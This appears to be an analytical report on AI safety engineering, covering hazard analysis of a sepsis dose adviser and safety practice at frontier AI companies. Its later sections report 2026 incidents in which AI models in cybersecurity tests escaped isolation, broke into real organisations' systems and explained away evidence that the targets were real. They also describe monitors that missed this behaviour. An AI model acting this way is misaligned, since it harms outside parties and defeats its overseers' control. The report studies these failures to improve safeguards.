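| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 3% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid: no fluid | 661 | 54% |
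| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

The original AI Clinician made these decisions less often than doctors in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. The team then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a value they found by trial and error. In total, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original model made 20,079, and the retrained model made 18,929, which is 12 percent fewer than the doctors. The four counts for doctors add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total, so the percentages should be considered approximate.

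Doctors made two of the "hazardous" decisions more than half the time, which suggests the definitions include some reasonable choices. Festor and colleagues note that doctors may tolerate low blood pressure in a patient who is otherwise fairly well, and that some of the patients were probably near the end of life. A lower count for the model therefore partly measures how well it fits the definitions. The retrained model still recommended "hazardous" decisions almost 19,000 times. Because the definitions are simple thresholds, an ordinary program, like the guard on the pedestrian detector in the first section, could block these recommendations and pass the cases to a doctor.

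Retraining slightly reduced the model's score on the team's measure of benefit, from 99.5 to 90, while doctors scored 0. The measure uses old records to estimate how patients would have done under different treatment decisions. These estimates depend on the reward the researchers chose, and the retrained model's score includes its penalties. The study did not cover AMLAS's deployment stage.

Imperial planned to test the system in hospitals next. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a test in "shadow mode", in which the system makes recommendations that the doctors on duty do not see. The protocol, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, covers four intensive care units in two hospital trusts. A second pilot, with a target of 64 participants, would show doctors the recommendations in real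 time to prepare for a randomised trial (MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study*). In June 2026, a copy of the pilot's registry entry, AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, listed the status as unknown and the last update as February 2023.

A review from May 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, finds that most evidence for AI guidance on fluids still comes from past records. Research models now include other safety limits. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) uses a guardian mechanism to keep the model within the range of patient states that its data cover. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) limits the patient's lactate to 8.5 millimoles per litre. Each team guards only against the hazards it thought of. York's penalty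 targets sudden dose changes rather than lactate, and a lactate limit would not necessarily prevent such changes.

### The people around the model

Some of York's own researchers, including Ibrahim Habli, who helped to develop AMLAS, think that this kind of assurance focuses too narrowly on the technology. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects that York's assurance programme had supported, including the AI Clinician study. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, had used a method for understanding the wider setting in which people would use the technology. Preston and colleagues say that the AI Clinician team could have considered that setting at several stages of AMLAS.

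The ambulance project used the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS), which describes work as a system of six interacting elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the physical environment and the external environment. A dose adviser is only one of the tools. On an intensive care unit, doctors usually set general limits, and nurses at the bedside adjust the vasopressor within them. A model that recommends a particular dose could therefore change who decides what (function allocation), even if its advice is good. Mark Sujan gives a related example in the University of York's *A systems perspective of AI in healthcare*. When nurses visit a patient to check an infusion pump, they also find out how the patient is feeling, and automating the pump could remove that visit.

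Preston and colleagues want evidence that the interactions between these elements keep the whole system acceptably safe. They mention workload, staffing, skills, handovers and loss of awareness when people become supervisors. A human factors team could gather this evidence for the sepsis adviser as follows.

| Topic | Possible problem | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Checking the advice takes time from other patients | Timed trials on a full unit, including nights |
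| Staffing | A nurse with too many patients does not question an odd dose | How often nurses query planted wrong doses at normal and reduced staffing |
| Handover | The next doctor does not know whether a dose came from a colleague or the model | What incoming doctors can say about the current treatment and the reasons for it |
| Trust | Doctors accept sharp changes because the advice is usually sound | How often they accept planted errors, with and without choosing a dose first |

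The objection is fair to the AI Clinician study but only partly fair to the sepsis work of Jia and colleagues, who started from the workflow and listed kinked lines and overloaded nurses among the causes. However, they concentrated on the five causes inside the model and left most of the other 14 to existing safeguards. They call for human factors specialists on such projects, but their own hazard team had no human factors specialists or nurses. The objection is also weakened because Preston and colleagues reviewed finished projects and did not measure how many extra hazards a broader method would have found. Their framework for human-centred assurance has not been written yet, so hospitals cannot use it to decide how much evidence is enough. In 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues including Sujan, proposed a safety case for the whole system.

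*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well doctors compensate for bad advice. The researchers first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions with one of three kinds of advice. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 percent of the time, whereas always following the advice would have led to the best treatment only 31.8 percent of the time. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment only 42.9 percent of the time. Leaving more of the reasoning to doctors may therefore produce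 worse decisions, and a human factors team should test this before choosing the display.

The results support the idea that doctors act as a safeguard, but an imperfect one. Physicians replaced 36 percent of the poor recommendations with the best treatment if they kept all the good ones, and about 45 percent if they discarded a fifth of the good ones. Both figures are below the two-thirds that the York model would need, although a sudden jump in dose is probably easier to spot than a slightly inferior treatment. The judgement of which treatment was best is also uncertain, because sepsis has no agreed treatment.

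Doctors may also rely on AI most for the decisions it handles worst. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine steps in treating sepsis but more open to it for complex ones, such as choosing a vasopressor. Only five people took part, so this finding is tentative.

None of the five was a nurse. The second AI Clinician pilot was also for doctors only, with nurses to follow in later studies. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, which used six simulated patients, an experimenter played the bedside nurse. Yet nurses are the ones who adjust the drug, and one safeguard in York's analysis is that they check with the doctor when a dose worries them. Nobody has yet shown how often they would do so when a doctor and a computer agree on the dose.

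### Two clinical safety officers

Two standards divide responsibility for the safety of health software in England's health service. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software, such as a hospital trust. Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, and keep a hazard log and a safety case. The manufacturer's safety case covers the product for its intended use. The hospital starts from that safety case and analyses the product as installed and used by its own staff under its own procedures.

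York used the 2018 edition of DCB0160, so a hospital buying such a system should check for later revisions of both standards. Jia and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the standards assume conventional software and do not suit machine learning well. The health service has since published a healthcare supplement to AMLAS, which helps a manufacturer assure the model itself.

| Question | Manufacturer (DCB0129) | Hospital (DCB0160) | What can fall between them |
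|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies hazards? | Analyses the product | Analyses it on the ward | Errors in the link to local records |
| Who defines the human role? | States the intended use | Sets procedures and staffing | Staff drop a step on which the manufacturer relied |
| Who approves changes? | Assesses each release | Decides whether to install it | New advice behind an unchanged screen |
| Who watches it in service? | Investigates reports | Records incidents | Bad advice that doctors reject and nobody reports |

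Moving the York model to England would expose the first gap. The model was trained on patients from Boston, where laboratories measure creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, in milligrams per decilitre. English laboratories use micromoles per litre, which makes the number for the same result 88 times larger. Jia and colleagues list a difference in units among the causes of a sudden dose change. The manufacturer might assume that the hospital converts the values, while the hospital's IT staff assume that the product does. The main safety requirement would also change meaning, because "clinician practice" referred to the practice of Boston doctors. If English doctors made sudden dose changes in 1 percent of patients, the model's 8 percent would be eight times the local rate.

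The second gap can arise without any change to the software. York's workflow requires doctors to choose a dose before they see the model's advice. Jia and colleagues expect hospitals to drop this step once they trust the model, but a busy unit might drop it earlier to save time. The manufacturer would have no new release to assess, and the hospital might not regard the shortcut as a change to an IT system, even though it would remove the main protection against doctors automatically agreeing with the model.

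An update that is an improvement for the manufacturer can also be a problem for the hospital. After retraining, the AI Clinician recommended more low-dose vasopressors. The manufacturer's officer could reasonably approve that change because it reduced the number of patients left with low blood pressure. But the hospital would have more patients on a drug that needs close monitoring, with the same number of nurses. The hospital's officer could assess this only if the manufacturer reported how the system's recommendations had changed, as well as its overall safety score.

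Jia and colleagues suggest monitoring deaths from sepsis once a model is in use. This is worth doing, but it detects problems slowly. If an update raised the death rate from 40 to 45 percent, a hospital would need about 1,500 patients before the update and 1,500 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A unit with 300 such patients a year would need five years to collect each group. Counts of sudden dose changes, rejected recommendations and nurses' queries would show a problem much sooner. The two officers could agree on these counts before the first installation, along with the levels at which the hospital switches the adviser off and the manufacturer must investigate.

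## Safety engineering inside frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. Customers use these models to write code, summarise medical notes and do thousands of other jobs that the developer never analysed, whereas the maker of a hospital dose adviser knows what its product is for. The companies' AI safety teams work mostly on alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), measuring dangerous abilities, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. After setting up these teams, the companies adopted hazard analysis and safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

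The companies' main public safety documents are their safety frameworks. A typical framework lists dangerous AI abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets the level of each at which the company must add safeguards. Twelve companies published frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold the companies to account.

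### The general model and its uses

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call work on the general model "upstream" safety and work on a particular use "downstream" safety. They use a humanoid robot to show why the setting matters. In a care home, the robot needs limits on its force because it touches frail people, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

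| | Upstream safety | Downstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The general model | A system in a stated setting |
| How people find risks | Measure what the model can do | Analyse hazards, their causes and their effects |
| Main controls | Further training, input filters, monitoring | Backup and varied components, highly reliable critical parts |
| Typical evidence | Evaluations and red teaming | A safety case |

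The upstream team should hand over what McDermid and colleagues call deviation classes, general ways the model goes wrong. One is distributional shift, where a model performs worse in conditions that differ from its training. The downstream engineers then have to work out what this shift could do in their system. For a self-driving car trained in France and sold in Germany, they would ask whether the road signs are the same, mean the same thing, and are the same size, since size affects the distance at which the car detects them.

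Suppose a shipping company adapts a language model to plan voyages. The model's developer reports that it tends to fill gaps in its information with plausible guesses. The company's engineers work through the route plan and find that a guessed depth, in a channel with no recent survey, could run the ship aground. They add an ordinary program that checks every leg against the official chart. The developer did not know that depths would matter, and the engineers could not easily have discovered the guessing themselves.

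The upstream team must also warn of what aviation engineers call particular risks, where one failure has far-reaching effects. For example, a bursting jet engine can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. McDermid and colleagues count dangerous abilities and the theft of a model's weights among these risks. They suggest that national AI regulators handle risks that cross many fields, such as booking systems failing at the same time across every kind of transport. Existing regulators would cover AI in their own fields and report any risks that reach further.

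In return, downstream engineers can tell the developer which errors lead to harm and how rare those errors must be. Red teams often bypass a model's safeguards in tens of percent of attempts, whereas a safety engineer may require that a system fail unsafely no more than once in a million hours. McDermid and colleagues say that how much this gap matters depends on how the model is used, which the frameworks mostly leave out.

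The exchange is still largely a proposal. The York researchers call the idea of deviation classes speculative, because engineers can define deviations from a conventional system's intended function, but a general model has no single intended function. It is also hard to analyse a component without knowing where it will be used. One of the researchers found this when advising on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to one axle or in some mixture of the two. Covering every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model can be used in far more ways.

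### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby, who trace aircraft accidents to requirements that missed a hazard, put four questions to the companies' frameworks:

1. What is the system? They want a boundary wide enough to include users, updates and the service around the model. US regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.
2. How good does it have to be? Someone must decide which risks are tolerable, and for whom. Minor harms can become intolerable when a service repeats them on a vast scale.
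3. How does the possible harm change development? Everyday methods applied with more effort do not produce a system that fails once in a billion hours. Critical systems need different methods.
4. How much should we trust it? The answer should come from a safety case whose writers look for reasons to doubt it.

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found that none of the company frameworks they examined covered hazard analysis, explicit safety requirements or independent guards. The frameworks relied on red teaming to find problems and on further training of the same model to correct them, an approach the two researchers compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

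Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) sharpened the argument a year later in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, which arranges systems by how much of the work AI does. A self-driving car contains plenty of conventional engineering, so its designers can treat the AI as an untrusted part and check it from outside. AI does more of the work in systems built for one purpose, such as logistics, more again in products that are little more than a wrapper around a language model, and the most in general assistants that act on a computer. As the share of AI grows, developers shift from using AI safely to trying to make the AI itself safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is backwards, because training will never remove all of a language model's huge number of individually rare defects, whereas an outside check can catch a defect that nobody predicted.

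Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a similar criticism of the first *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote for governments. Its glossary defines a system as one or more models with parts such as an interface and filters, which leaves out people. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, which Dobbe says is closer to component reliability. Readers who adopt these definitions will tend to overlook controls such as staff training, working procedures or bans on some uses. Dobbe adds that developers are responsible for preventing harm from malfunctions they can foresee, and should not leave lay users to spot the errors. He concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical organisations would do better with simpler models.

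### When the model has no fixed use

Hazard analysis starts from a particular use, and a company that releases a model to the public cannot list all its uses. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty and suggest analysing representative uses in detail. They also suggest borrowing the nuclear industry's practice of choosing the worst credible events a plant must withstand, such as the largest likely tsunami. They admit that a list of such events for AI may never be complete.

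But companies do know precisely how they use their own models. They train and test models, and their staff use them for daily work. Each of these activities has a known set of computers, connections and responsible people, so a safety engineer could analyse it as thoroughly as a braking system.

Another reply is that the model may itself be the hazard. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even when it works perfectly. A hospital's safeguards on its own use of the model don't reduce that danger, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any outside checks. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that hazards can come from a system's capabilities as well as its failures, but they would still look for protection both inside and outside the system, including in society's ability to adapt.

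Dobbe is right that nobody can show a model is safe without considering how it will be used. But a developer can show that a model is dangerous across a wide range of uses, and is often the only party able to do so before release. Upstream tests are therefore necessary, even if they can never be sufficient. A series of accidents in 2026 provided evidence about both sides of the argument.

### Models that left their tests

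On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. It says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

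All four incidents happened in exercises built by the security company Irregular. The model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts did not specify which systems were in bounds. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

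| Model | How its written reasoning treated the situation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly called its surroundings simulated, despite strong evidence against this | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems |
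| Internal research model | Checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy | Stopped when it recognised the mistake |

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information. By September it instead described two alignment problems, biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

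Experiments with the transcripts led to this revision. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in its run and edited the evidence in front of it. Clearer signs of a real network made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same results without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to judge them real. The model could therefore recognise what the evidence showed, but something about being deep in the task affected how it interpreted it. When Anthropic ran similar tests on the research model, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was more responsive and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

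### Which review could have caught it

Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause and says it exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour. Several disciplines could have stopped the accident. The assignments below are a judgement based on Anthropic's account.

| What went wrong | Discipline | Review that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies thought the connection was closed | Systems engineering | A test of the connection from inside the exercise before each run |
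| No limits in the prompt, and a fictional target with a real company's name | System safety | A hazard analysis that asked what would happen if the model reached something real |
| A target the model could not reach | Software assurance | A check that each exercise has a solution |
| The model explained away evidence and carried on | AI assurance | An audit with mixed signals and no permitted solution |
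| Nobody stepped in during runs that lasted many hours | Human factors, safety management system | An assigned person with live alerts and the power to stop a run |

The systems engineering check, trying to reach the internet from inside the exercise, would have taken the least effort and exposed the fault immediately. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs led to the three incidents it first reported. A reviewer picking transcripts at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one of the six.

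The fault lasted at least from January to July and lay at a boundary between two organisations. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Meta attributed a similar incident to a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

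AI assurance failed separately, in that Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that both mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no solution within the permitted bounds. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic is unsure how well a simulated test predicts real behaviour.

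An earlier training decision had probably made matters worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting that it was blocked. The other skipped this practice, and its training also penalised unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls removing the practice a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

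A safety manager would have recognised this as a change that needed approval. The staff who liked the second version had good reasons, and the tests gave no clear warning. But when results fall within normal variation, the test may be too weak to detect a real difference. A rule set in advance would have required the team that wanted to remove a safety measure to show that the model was still good enough without it.

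Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have flagged the incidents. One monitor, which uses a Claude model to read transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning in the transcript led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. With the research model, the reasoning helped, because the monitor detected the harm mainly when the model wrote about it. A safety engineer would therefore run two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that sees only the actions. Together they would probably have flagged all three incidents, with some additional false alarms.

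Human factors specialists would worry about those false alarms. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training exercises as false positives, which left the exercises in use too long. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could handle them.

The incidents support Bloomfield and Rushby's view that companies should work on safe use. The use was known, and an ordinary check outside the model would have prevented the harm. But the OpenAI incident shows the limits of that advice, because its models escaped a supposedly sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. The people who design a containment system need to know how capable the model is and how persistently it will try to get past a boundary, and they can learn this only from upstream tests. Frontier companies therefore need both kinds of safety work that McDermid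 and colleagues describe for the same computing environment.

### What the companies have adopted

Anthropic now requires its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable and monitor runs live. They must also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, because an instruction still applies when the network is misconfigured. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it built them after studying those incidents, so the next one will be a better test.

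OpenAI has moved closer to the documentation practices of the older disciplines. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

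McDermid and colleagues describe four arguments that researchers have proposed for safety cases. A company can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would prevent it, that the model reliably behaves well although it could cause the harm, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it. They are sceptical of the last argument because two models trained on the same data probably share weaknesses. Anthropic's tests could not rely on the first, because they were meant to measure what the model could do. A safety case for the tests would have rested on controls, and a reviewer who asked for the evidence would have found one network setting that nobody had checked.

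OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards at each stage. Containment matters most during research. Once staff use the model, it can reach more of the internet and the company's own systems, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI acknowledges that the safety case process slows releases.

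OpenAI also has a central halt system called Control Room. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job receives an identification number, and the servers that run the model check that the number is still authorised before producing output. After a stop order, output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the servers refuse all requests, which follows the functional safety practice of failing to a safe state. OpenAI put the check in the servers because research code changes too often to be relied on for a critical protection.

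CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders the stop. OpenAI has not published figures on false alarms or how often it has used the system. In runs as long as Anthropic's, the time needed to notice a problem would matter far more than the time needed to halt the job. A halted job can also keep running its own code without the model, so a program the model had already started might continue.

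On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a network configuration flaw, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The pause was costly, and Uber's test programme had nobody independent who could make that kind of decision. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The people who can overrule the safety group are therefore also responsible for the company's growth.

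Outside assessors may provide some balance. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four organisations access to its internal models and systems, and that one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run. The article also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth before safety. All four assessors specialise in AI, and none is known for hazard analysis or human factors, whose practitioners would have asked who was watching the tests.

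*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes templates for the safety cases that companies are starting to write. Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional form suits AI badly. Developers discover a model's abilities after training, so the list of claims is never final. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so the evidence often shows only that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces, which may never have had a safety assessment. They would update the case with live test and monitoring results, and have regulators or accredited reviewers check it before approval. They illustrate the method with a system that evaluates government tenders, but no frontier company has reported using it.

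Customers that build products on a general model often cannot freeze the version they assessed, because the developer may update the model without notice. The shipping company in the earlier example might have a careful safety case for a model it no longer uses. To keep the case valid, it would need a contract that requires the developer to announce each change in advance and report any new ways the model goes wrong.
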